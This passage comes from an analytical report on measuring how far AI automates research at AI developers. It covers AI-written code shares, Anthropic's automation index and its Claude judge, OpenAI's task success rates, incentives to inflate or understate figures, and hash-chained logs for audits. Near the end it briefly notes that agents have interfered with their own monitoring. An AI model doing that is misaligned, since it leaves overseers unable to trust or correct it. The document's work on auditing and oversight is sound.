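That reply overlooks the possibility that AI writes lines people would otherwise have written themselves. If people now write *h* times as many lines as before and the AI's share is *s*, total output has grown by a factor of

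$$\frac{h}{1-s}$$

If AI writes 90% of merged code, total output is ten times as high as before if people write as much as they used to, twice as high if they write a fifth as much, and unchanged if they write a tenth as much. A 90% share is therefore compatible with a small productivity gain, even if code quality hasn't fallen. Anthropic's later figures support Redwood Research for the period in question, since code per engineer had risen only 2.5-fold by the end of 2025. By mid-2026 it had risen eightfold, so volume alone no longer ruled out a fourfold gain, and the disagreement then depends on how valuable the additional lines are.

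### What more code is worth

Kwa's note tries to work out how much more a researcher gets done when code output rises eightfold. Its simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else a researcher produces. If AI speeds up only the code, a researcher's output rises by

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where *M* is the growth in code and β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is 2.83. Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, *U* is about 2.75, and if it is nearly a perfect one, about 3.07.

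The model assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa gives reasons to doubt this, one of which is that code written with AI may be wordier. In METR's first trial, ten programmers completed tasks both with and without AI. Their changes were longer when they could use it, by an estimated factor of between 1.22 and 2.57. Dividing by a central value of 1.83 cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the simple model then gives 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level. But Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated as people stop reading it.

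The other main reason is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. After weighing these doubts, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make researchers at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree. Research as a whole would speed up less, because it also needs computing power.

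Extra code can be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A line count couldn't distinguish those fixes from 800 patches of the same length that achieved nothing.

The company that He and colleagues studied offers a stricter test because its official target was a count of code changes. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told research and development staff to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. He and colleagues analysed 28 months of records on 802 developers and found that pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company had labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

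He and colleagues found little sign that staff had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Little changed when the order came, but each developer's output rose by about 12% when that developer began using AI, and kept rising with use. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

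These checks are good evidence against splitting but weaker evidence against padding, since wordier code would also make pull requests longer. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, but the records don't show whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. AI also wasn't responsible for the entire doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and put the gain linked to AI use at 1.46-fold. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

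The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, so there was no visible collapse in quality. But people revert only the faults they notice, and they were looking less closely. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025. If 89% is also right for early 2025, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

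Human review is thinning in public code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that by June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without detectable AI. Merged code is better evidence than generated code because someone examined and accepted it, so it becomes weaker evidence as reviewers examine less.

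More code also need not mean more finished software. If a company's coding activity triples but its software releases increase by only 50%, each release has twice as much coding activity behind it as before. The releases may have become larger, or the additional code may be waiting for review, testing or decisions that AI has not sped up.

Releases are only a partial guide to research, because much research code serves one experiment and never reaches a customer. The closest equivalent to a release might be a change that improves the next model, but few changes do that, and it can take months to find out which ones did.

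Epoch AI tried another way of valuing code in the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. For each merged pull request, three leading AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce the change. On a small but growing share of contributors' days, the estimate for one person's work exceeded 24 hours. This method should discount padding better than a line count does, provided the models recognise it. It would still give full credit to a well-made feature that nobody needs, and the estimates are less certain than line counts. But since the code is public, anyone can repeat the exercise with different models or with human engineers.

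### Popular and easy to inflate

The share of code written by AI is probably the most widely published of these figures, because every software company already has a repository and a percentage of code needs less explanation than an agent-workday. It is also good advertising for a company that sells coding agents, since customers who can't rerun an AI developer's experiments can still hope to match this figure.

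The figure is also very cheap to change. As with experiments, raising the AI share from 80% to 90% with filler means doubling the total, but lines of code cost far less than runs. If a line takes about ten tokens, a company that merges a million lines a month would need ten million tokens to add another million lines. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price of $30 per million output tokens, that would cost $300. The agent would also have to read some code, and somebody would have to approve the result, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer.

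A company can also raise the share of code credited to agents without adding filler. It can have an agent reformat old files, so that thousands of lines people wrote years ago are counted again as the agent's. It can have an agent commit a copy of an outside library. It can leave generated files out of the count, which removes mostly unattributed lines from the denominator. Each of these can also be an ordinary engineering decision by someone who doesn't know about the published figure.

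It is just as easy to undercount AI-written code. If a company relies on co-author trailers and a developer turns them off, perhaps because they clutter the history, the company will count all of that developer's AI-written code as human work.

Anthropic reports that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding, but agents still tend to write at length. Counting only lines that survive for several months would exclude code that people soon delete, and counting tests separately would show how much of the remaining code they make up. When people review less, however, more padding would survive and be counted because nobody has read it and deleted it.

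## Automation ratings derived from work records

Logged counts of GPU-hours, tokens, runs and merged lines don't show who led the work, which is what people want to know when a developer claims that AI does its research. The counts could be the same whether a researcher spent a week dictating every step of an experiment to an agent or described the aim in one sentence and came back for the result. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to find out who led it by having AI models read the records of individual tasks and rate them. Anthropic rated how far Claude had taken over each kind of task, while OpenAI rated whether agents had succeeded at the tasks that researchers gave them.

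### Six levels of automation

Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that lists the tasks involved in about 1,000 US jobs, and economists use it to study which jobs AI might affect. Its descriptions are too broad to track AI research. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. It then rated how much current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5.

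| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for example to look something up or polish a write-up |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, but a person drives and reviews all of it |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
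| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The test of more mathematics data from the earlier example could fall at any of the top three levels.

- At AL3, the researcher chooses the twelve proportions, asks the agent for a new data pipeline, reads the code and tells the agent to launch the runs. The agent plots the scores, and the researcher decides what they mean.
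- At AL4, the researcher only asks whether more worked problems would help. The agent chooses the proportions, writes the pipeline, restarts the crashed runs and drafts the conclusions. The researcher looks in twice, asks for one more benchmark and approves the write-up.
- At AL5, the agent takes the question from a queue, runs the test and adds the best mixture to the recipe for the next model. Nobody looks unless something breaks.

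AL4 and AL5 differ mainly in supervision, so a change in review policy can move tasks from one level to the other, just as it can change how runs are classified under the approval rule.

The rating also depends on where a task begins. In the AL4 version, a person had the idea. If "decide what to test" counts as a separate task, it is rated AL0, and the AL4 rating applies only to the rest. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It describes its ratings as quite subjective. It also suggests that developers could sort their own usage logs by the tasks on the list.

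### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index on September 17, 2026, together with its compute shares. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown only days before, and that Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements. Anthropic built the index in six steps.

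1. For each week of July 2026, Anthropic sampled 20% of the staff in the relevant departments.
2. A Claude agent read the sampled employees' Slack messages and documents and listed the tasks they had worked on. This produced about 15,000 tasks.
3. Anthropic grouped the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes, from broad kinds of work to narrow ones. Of these, 378 are the narrowest categories, IT之家 reports, which works out at about 40 tasks each.
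4. It froze the tree, so that later ratings would cover the same kinds of work. Statistical offices do something similar when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods.
5. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did.
6. A separate Claude model acted as judge and assigned an automation level on the basis of that research.

Fifteen thousand tasks are a much broader base than the 16 employees in Anthropic's February survey, but the sample could still miss unusual work. If Anthropic drew a fresh sample of staff each week, about 59% of the staff was sampled at least once in four weeks, so a task that only one person does had a 41% chance of being missed.

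For August, the index put 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work at AL4, where Claude leads. The figure for February was below 1%. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Subtracting one share from the other shows that between 64% and 74% of the work was at exactly AL3. Most of the work was thus one level below the threshold for the headline figure, and some of it may have been close to crossing. A rise of 25 percentage points could mean that a quarter of the work moved up a single level while the rest stayed where it was. That would be a substantial change in six months, but much less dramatic than "from under 1% to 26%" sounds. The same threshold affects extrapolations of the index, such as one by the writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which the index plausibly nears full automation by the end of 2027.

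The rise in the index isn't enough by itself to support Pistillo and colleagues' interpretation that companies increasingly hand important decisions, such as safety assessments, to AI agents. At AL4 a person still supervises the work and approves the result, and the 26% could consist entirely of tasks such as writing code and watching runs. Pistillo and colleagues also find that companies have handed over decision-making less than any other part of research.

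The absence of AL5 work is not very reassuring either, because a company where Claude led every task and people approved the results would still have none. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

### Agreement between the judge and staff

Anthropic checked the judge's ratings by asking staff to rate tasks as well. The judge and the staff member chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task chose the same level only 35% of the time.

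Staff are probably better at rating how automated their work is than at estimating how much time AI saves them, because they only have to remember who did what. Their ratings are therefore a reasonable standard, and the judge agreed with staff more closely than staff agreed with each other.

The 97% agreement within one level is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. It can't confirm that Claude leads 26% of the work, because that figure depends on the line between two neighbouring levels. A judge that rated every task AL3 without reading anything would be within one level of every staff rating from AL2 to AL4, but would put the share of work that Claude leads at zero.

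Exact agreement is more informative, but a judge can easily match staff more often than they match each other. Suppose 40% of staff would rate a task AL3, 30% AL2 and 30% AL4. Two staff members chosen at random would agree 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). A judge that always picks the most common rating would agree with a randomly chosen staff member 40% of the time.

The three figures also fit together poorly. If 59% of staff choose the judge's level and another 38% choose the level directly above or below, two staff members should agree with each other at least

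$$0.59^2 + 0.19^2 + 0.19^2 \approx 0.42$$

of the time. Dividing the 38% unevenly between the two neighbouring levels would only increase this figure, and so would differences between tasks. Yet pairs of staff agreed 35% of the time. The sample of pairs may have been small, or the two comparisons may have covered different tasks. Staff may also have seen the judge's rating or its evidence before giving their own, in which case the 59% would overstate how well the judge does.

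Even an unbiased judge can overstate the share of work at AL4, because so much work is just below that threshold. Suppose 20% of the work is truly at AL4 and 70% at AL3, and the judge mistakes one task in ten at each level for the other. It moves 7% of the work up and only 2% down, so it reports 25% at AL4. The February result is somewhat reassuring because it was below 1%. If most work was already at AL3 by then, a judge that wrongly promoted one task in ten would have reported several percent. However, if the judge had access to the dates, it might have rated February's work lower because the models were older.

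A table of every combination of staff and judge ratings would be more useful than the three percentages. The two important entries are how often staff chose AL3 when the judge chose AL4, and how often they did the reverse.

### Errors that the two models share

The judge relies on research done by another Claude model. If that model overlooks the human decisions behind a tenth of the tasks, the judge can give those tasks the wrong level even if it weighs every file correctly. Adding more judges would not fix the error, because they would be reading the same files.

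Work records are likely to omit some contributions. Ideas that people work out in conversation may leave no trace, so AI's role can look larger than it was. It can also look smaller, because a researcher who works with an agent in a coding tool all afternoon may never mention it in Slack.

Park's (2026) Korean summary of Anthropic's publication, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, lists two things outsiders would need to verify the index: a common method and a check of the judge by third parties or by another company's model. Another company's model could show whether Claude rates its own work generously, but it could not find human decisions that are missing from the files. To find those, somebody would have to repeat the research step for a sample of tasks, using interviews and the logs of the coding tools.

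The sampling is likely to miss work at the top of the scale. Anthropic listed the tasks in its employees' messages and documents, where work that agents do with no human involvement is least likely to appear. Anthropic's employment study showed that it does have agents that run without an employee directing them. The finding that no work was at AL5 may be correct, but this method would tend to produce it even if it were wrong. A second sample that starts from agents' sessions would help to show whether it is correct.

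Anthropic will presumably want to replace the judge as its models improve, and a new judge may be stricter or more lenient. To keep the ratings comparable over time, Anthropic could have both judges rate the same month of work and publish the difference.

### A basket of work from July

Freezing the list of tasks keeps the index from moving merely because staff do more coding one month and more planning the next. The disadvantage is that the list describes work in July, while the published comparison runs from February to August.

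Some of July's tasks may have been rare in February because they became worth doing only after agents could do most of the work. Dashboards for a single experiment are a likely example. These tasks count as Claude-led work in the August figure, but they lower the February figure because the few people who did them then mostly worked by hand. An index based on February's tasks would probably have risen less.

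Other tasks may have disappeared in the meantime. Suppose researchers spent hours in February restarting crashed runs, and by July a program that used an agent did this without sending staff a message. The task would no longer appear in staff messages, so the index would miss one of the clearest cases of automation and the August figure would be too low. Without a task list from February, nobody can tell which of the two effects was larger.

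The list will also become less accurate over time. Agents create new work for people, such as checking what dozens of agents did overnight, and an index that leaves this out will overstate automation. Epoch AI also warns of new tasks, and points out that automated research may not need some of the old ones. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their main findings, but AI systems could inform each other in other ways. A list based on human work could miss such research altogether.

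Inflation statistics have the same problem, so statistical offices regularly update the basket of goods and services. They measure an overlapping period with both the old and new baskets so that they can join the two series. Anthropic could similarly draw a new sample each quarter and rate one month with both the old and new samples.

### How weights move the headline

An index also needs a rule for how much each kind of task counts:

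$$\text{AI-led share} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \ell_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of task type *k*, and $\ell_k$ is 1 if the task type is at AL4 or above and 0 otherwise. The table shows an invented index with five task types whose weights change but whose levels do not.

| Type of task | Level | Equal weights | Weekly staff hours before agents | Weekly staff hours now | Tasks in the records |
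|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write experiment code | AL4 | 1 | 40 | 8 | 60 |
| Monitor runs | AL4 | 1 | 15 | 2 | 100 |
| Build datasets | AL3 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Analyse results | AL3 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Decide what to test | AL2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| **AI-led share** | | **40%** | **55%** | **18%** | **80%** |

The same work can produce an overall automation rating from 18% to 80%, depending on the counting method. Counting tasks gives the highest rating because monitoring consists of many small tasks, while the team decides what to test only four times.

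Weighting by current staff hours produces the lowest figure, and that figure can fall as agents improve, because a task loses weight when people spend less time on it. If agents became so good at coding that staff spent two hours on it instead of eight, the AI-led share would fall from 18% to 8%. OpenAI said in September that it expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort. Weighting by hours from before agents arrived avoids the problem, but those hours become harder to estimate every year.

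With equal weights, the result depends on how finely the index's designers divide the work. If they split "Monitor runs" into three types, each at AL4, the share rises from 40% to 57%. Of the 542 nodes in Anthropic's tree, 164 are broader categories above the 378 narrowest ones, so an average over all 542 would count some work more than once.

None of these weights reflects how much a task matters to the research. Deciding what to test takes a tenth of the original hours, but a bad decision can waste all the work that follows. If an organisation publishes the automation level of each type of task alongside several sets of weights, readers can see how much the headline rating depends on the choice of weights.

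### OpenAI's success rates for delegated tasks

OpenAI instead started with agents' sessions. A classifier, itself an AI agent, judged whether the agents had done what researchers wanted on each task and estimated how long a person would have needed for it. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by estimated time, as a proxy for difficulty.

According to its September report, success rates in several of these groups generally rose between January and July. Agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

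In November, OpenAI published figures on how often agents succeeded at tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46%, a figure The Rundown AI also reports. The other 54% includes both failed tasks and tasks that succeeded after somebody intervened. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

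The success rate depends on which tasks have a clear outcome. In September OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and points on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out the small points removes noise, but leaving out the uncertain tasks could change the rate a lot. For example, if the classifier can't tell what happened in 30 of 100 tasks, and 32 of the other 70 succeeded, the measured rate is 46%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The uncertain tasks are also unlikely to be typical, because code that passes its tests is much easier to judge than an argument for dropping a line of research.

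The estimated times are uncertain too. If the classifier estimates three hours for a job that would take a person one hour, an easy task enters the two-to-four-hour group and probably raises that group's success rate. OpenAI could check the estimates by timing people on a sample of tasks, although fewer researchers now do such work by hand.

The rate of unassisted success also depends on how readily people intervene. A researcher watching a single session may step in at the first odd decision, and the task no longer counts as unassisted, even if the agent would have recovered. With four sessions open, the same researcher steps in less often. Some tasks that advice would have saved will then fail, but others will change from assisted to unassisted successes even though the agent has not improved.

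OpenAI's 46% is easy to confuse with Anthropic's 26%. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its AI R&D work, while OpenAI's is a share of only the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If OpenAI's researchers delegated 30% of their tasks of that length, agents would be finishing about 14% of all such tasks unaided.

### When people change what they delegate

As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may stop delegating the tasks that usually fail, which would raise the success rate even if no agent had improved. In Udinmwen's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of complex inference coding tasks. An organisation whose agents did only these two kinds of task would have an overall success rate of 46% if checks made up 39% of the tasks, and 57% if they made up 60%.

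Growing confidence has the opposite effect, because people then give the agents harder work. In this invented example, the agents become much better at both kinds of task, but their overall success rate falls.

| | March | November |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 48 of 80 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Difficult tasks | 2 of 20 (10%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
| **All tasks** | **50 of 100 (50%)** | **45 of 100 (45%)** |

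In OpenAI's September data, researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, which suggests growing ambition. Grouping tasks by estimated time removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The doubling from 23% to 46% may therefore understate how much the agents improved. It could also overstate the improvement if researchers mainly learned to avoid tasks in the group that suited the agents poorly.

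OpenAI could separate the effect of changes in the agents from the effect of changes in the task mix by taking a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March and rerunning them with the November agents. The mix of tasks would then be fixed, as it is in Anthropic's index, and any change in the success rate would come from the agents. The rerun would still not show how agents perform on work that nobody delegated in March. To measure that, the company would have to choose some research tasks at random and give them to agents whether or not the researchers thought it a good idea, and it would lose time on every task that failed.

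## Falsified figures and how they would show

A company that measures its own agents has a stake in the result. The errors described so far can all happen by accident, but a company could also produce them on purpose. It might want a figure that is too high or too low, depending on the audience.

### Motives in both directions

High figures help AI developers sell agents, raise money and recruit. Chan and colleagues expect organisations with strong results on research benchmarks to publish them for marketing and recruiting, and warn that weak results could go unreported. In July, METR said that accounts of what AI has contributed to research are similarly biased towards successes. If a company tracks twenty figures and publishes only the five that rose most, readers will overestimate how fast automation is advancing, even if all five are accurate.

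A public deadline adds to the pressure. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. The announcement and the success rate are compatible, because the definition allows human direction and covers only well-defined tasks. But OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result, and under a stricter definition it might have missed the deadline.

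Low figures help a company avoid safety measures and regulation. Several developers have said they will take precautions once AI speeds up research by a certain amount. Chan and colleagues described these thresholds in March 2026. Anthropic's was AI that compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's "High" level was a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A regulator could reasonably ask whether an organisation that runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday has already passed that level. Counting only the minutes when agents were producing text would lower the ratio and make the question easier for the organisation to answer.

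Risk reports also tempt developers to understate the figure for AI-designed experiments. Delaney and colleagues count such experiments as evidence that a model has the means to do harm, so a low figure helps a developer argue that its model lacks those means.

Chan and colleagues suggest that individual researchers might understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations, while staff whose managers reward AI use have reason to overstate it.

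These pressures can offset each other. If a company publishes one figure under one definition, investors and regulators can both read it, so the company can't exaggerate to investors without alarming regulators. This check no longer works if the company uses a different definition for each audience.

### When faking doesn't pay

Suppose a company gains *G* if people believe a high figure. Faking the figure costs *C*. With probability *p*, somebody exposes the fake, and the company then loses *L* in fines, lawsuits and trust. Faking doesn't pay if

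$$C + pL > G$$

A figure separates honest companies from dishonest ones if it is expensive to fake but a company with truly automated research can produce it cheaply from records it already keeps. Economists call this a costly signal. The cost has to fall on the faker in particular, because a figure that costs every company $10 million to compile doesn't help distinguish between them.

Small exaggerations are harder to deter than large ones because they take little effort and are hard to notice. They can also spread. If readers expect every company to add 20% and discount all figures to match, an honest company looks worse than it is and has a reason to add 20% too.

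A company can create a false impression in three ways.

- *Altering records.* It adds runs that never took place, or deletes some that did.
- *Redefining.* It leaves the records alone and changes what counts as an experiment, as running time or as the AI's work.
- *Filler.* It has agents do real work that nobody needs, so that the records are true and the total is larger.

Editing a database takes little effort, so *C* in the inequality is small, but the result is a false statement, so *L* can be very large. Altering the data also requires accomplices. If thirty people have to know about it, and each independently has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them will.

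A company can redefine an agent-workday with one line in a database query. In the earlier example of a researcher with four open sessions, the same day came to 0.5 or 5 agent-workdays depending on whether waiting counted. Redefining also carries little risk, because a figure that matches its stated definition isn't false. *C* and *L* are therefore both close to zero, and the condition fails however likely somebody is to notice.

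### What filler costs

Filler has a price that outsiders can estimate. Take an organisation of 1,000 researchers that wants to raise its agent-workdays per human workday from 3.1, OpenAI's figure for August, to 5.7, the figure for October. It needs

$$(5.7 - 3.1) \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}600$$

more agent-workdays every day. If each costs $100, that is $260,000 a day, or $65 million over a year of 250 working days. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's own increase came about in this way.

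The $100 is an assumption and could be too high or too low. If open sessions count as running time, some agents may be idle and cost almost nothing. Busy agents can cost more. Dividing OpenAI's October median of $2,400 a day by its average of 5.7 agent-workdays gives about $420 per agent-workday at public prices. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with an average, and a developer's own cost is below the public price.

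An extra $260,000 a day of filler would be hard to see in OpenAI's spending. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users there use up to $23,000 a day each, so eleven of them could account for about that much. If half of the 1,000 researchers use at least $2,400 a day, the total is at least $1.2 million a day. Emberson found that OpenAI researchers' usage was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, a daily total of $1.2 million grows by $260,000 in less than nine days, so the filler would look like growth that came slightly early.

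The cost is also small next to what a large developer might gain. If a company is worth $1 trillion and a better-looking figure raises its value by 0.01%, it gains $100 million. The filler costs $65 million, which leaves a profit of $35 million unless the developer is exposed. If exposure would cost $1 billion, a 3.5% chance of it is enough to cancel the expected profit.

An auditor with access to the agents' transcripts could make detection much more likely. Filler would account for 2,600 of the organisation's 5,700 daily agent-workdays, or 46% of the running time, so an auditor who picked ten hours of agent work at random would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding no filler among them. Recognising it would be harder, because a competent faker would choose work that may be useful, such as rerunning old benchmarks "to check for regressions", over something plainly wasteful like counting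 to a million.

Some Amazon employees inflated their AI usage figures for little apparent reward. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports in *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* that Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. Some staff then used an in-house tool called MeshClaw to set agents to work on unnecessary tasks. In May, Fortune (2026) noted reports of similar behaviour at Microsoft and Meta, and doubted that Amazon's rankings affected much beyond prestige. Amazon closed one leaderboard, KiroRank, on May 29. It told Fortune (2026) that only some employees had used KiroRank and that it discourages using token counts to measure developers' productivity.

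Some executives had encouraged heavy use. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 did not use $250,000 of tokens. By that standard, 1,000 such engineers would use $250 million of tokens a year, and the $65 million of filler would be about a quarter of that.

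To deter falsification, inflating the figure has to cost more than it gains for everyone who can do it, including people who don't pay for it. An Amazon employee who generated filler spent almost nothing, so even a trivial gain was reason enough. An AI developer could likewise publish an inflated figure even if its managers were honest, since they may not know about the filler and certainly didn't want to pay for it.

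### Ranking the figures

This table compares the five kinds of figure on one scale, using a hypothetical developer that has 1,000 researchers, spends $1 billion a year on experiments, runs ten experiments per researcher each month, and merges a million lines of code a month. The prices are those used in earlier sections.

| Figure | Increase | Filler for one year | What an altered record would have to match |
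|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run share of experimental compute | 30% to 50% | $400 million | Chip purchases, cloud invoices, electricity |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 to 5.7 | $65 million | Chips assigned to inference |
| Number of experiments | Fourfold, with tiny runs | $54,000 to $108,000 | Saved settings and results |
| AI share of merged code | 80% to 90% | $3,600, plus the code that agents must read | Engineers' own copies of the code |
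| Automation rating | One level higher | Almost nothing | Messages and documents inside the company |

Inflating the compute figure takes the most resources, and inflating ratings takes the fewest. The company can raise a rating without running any agents. It can reword the instructions to the model that judges the tasks, or staff can describe their work in messages as though the agent had led it. The differences are so large that moderate errors in the assumptions don't affect the order, except that the top two figures could change places at a company with many agents and few chips for experiments.

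The ranking assumes that the definitions stay fixed. If the company may change them, it can alter any of the five figures with almost no effort.

Ranking the figures by how easy they are to understate gives yet another order. Even agents' share of compute is easy to understate, because submitting their jobs under people's names requires no extra chips.

Merged code is among the easiest records to pad with filler but one of the hardest to alter afterwards, because git links every commit to the one before it and most engineers have a copy of the history on their own machines.

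### Making later changes visible

Git makes this link with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code.

A developer can protect any log in the same way. The code for each new entry covers the entry itself and the previous code:

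$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and the double bar joins two pieces of text. If somebody edits entry 500 of a 10,000-entry log, $h_{500}$ and every later code change, including the last. Anyone who saved the last code before the edit can recompute the chain and see that its last code no longer matches the saved one.

But somebody outside the company must have saved that code. Otherwise, the company can edit an entry, recompute the 9,500 codes that follow in well under a second, and have a new chain that looks intact. Publishing the latest code every day solves this problem and also stops the company from showing one version of the log to an auditor and another to a regulator.

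To check one entry in a chain, an outsider also needs every later entry, and the company may want to keep those secret. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining the entries in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one code, the root, is left. For a toy version using ordinary arithmetic, suppose four runs used 40, 16, 40 and 64 GPU-hours. We combine two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits.

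| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine runs 1 and 2 | 3 × 40 + 7 × 16 = 232 | 32 |
| Combine runs 3 and 4 | 3 × 40 + 7 × 64 = 568 | 68 |
| Combine the two results into the root | 3 × 32 + 7 × 68 = 572 | 72 |

The company publishes only the number 72. Months later, an auditor asks about run 2. The company says the run used 16 GPU-hours and supplies two more numbers, the 40 beside it and the 68 from the other branch. The auditor combines 40 and 16 to get 32, then combines 32 and 68 to get 72, which matches the published number. If the company had claimed 96 GPU-hours instead, the auditor would have got 92 and then 52, which does not match.

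The toy rule gives no protection, because a false claim of 116 GPU-hours also leads to 72. SHA-256 fixes this. In a real tree, the bottom row holds hashes of the entries, and a random number is added to each entry before hashing so that nobody can work it out by trying likely values. The auditor then learns nothing about the neighbouring runs. Checking one entry among a million takes only about twenty extra codes.

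Dates need separate protection because they come from the company's own clocks, and git accepts any date a machine gives it. The company can send each day's root to a timestamping service run by another organisation, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it without ever seeing the log. The signature shows that the log existed by that time, but the company could have written the entries earlier. To rule that out, the company can add something unpredictable to the log each morning, such as the previous day's closing share prices.

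The signer of a commit uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signed text hasn't changed. Developers could give agents their own private keys, so that code from an agent carries the agent's signature instead of the researcher's. That would be better than a trailer, which a person can type by hand, but it still wouldn't prove who wrote the code.

With all of these protections in place, an outsider can confirm that nobody has changed the log since a certain date, but not that the original entries were true. If the scheduler recorded "launched by agent" for a job that a person launched, the hash chain preserves the false entry. The protections also can't reveal work done on a cluster that never wrote to the log. Logs that agents can write to are weaker evidence, because agents have interfered with their own monitoring.

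The same tools can protect definitions. Before the month begins, a company can timestamp its attribution rule, its rule for waiting time and the instructions to any model that acts as judge. Afterwards it can't pick the version that gives the best result without leaving a trace, unless it timestamped several versions and shows only one. Publishing the text in advance prevents this.

### Checking records against each other

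To check whether the original entries are true, an auditor has to compare them with records produced separately. This comparison, called reconciliation, works because the same activity leaves traces in several places.

Suppose a developer reports that its agents process 10¹² tokens a day. Assume that one GPU processes 2,500 tokens a second, averaged over reading and writing. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the work needs

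$$\frac{10^{12}}{86{,}400 \times 2{,}500} \approx 4{,}630 \text{ GPUs}$$

running all day. Other records should then contain traces of about 4,630 busy chips.

| Record | Expected amount per day | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | 111,000 GPU-hours of inference | The developer |
| Cloud invoice | $167,000 to $333,000, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour | The cloud provider |
| Electricity | 156 megawatt-hours, at an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per GPU including cooling | The electricity supplier |

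If the developer had processed half as many tokens as it claimed and doubled the figure in the gateway log, the other records would imply about 2,315 GPUs, which would contradict the claim.

Reconciling the token log with the chip count also catches understatement. If the true total is 10¹² tokens and the developer deletes half of them from the log, the remaining tokens account for only half of the 4,630 chips, and the developer has to explain what the other half were doing.

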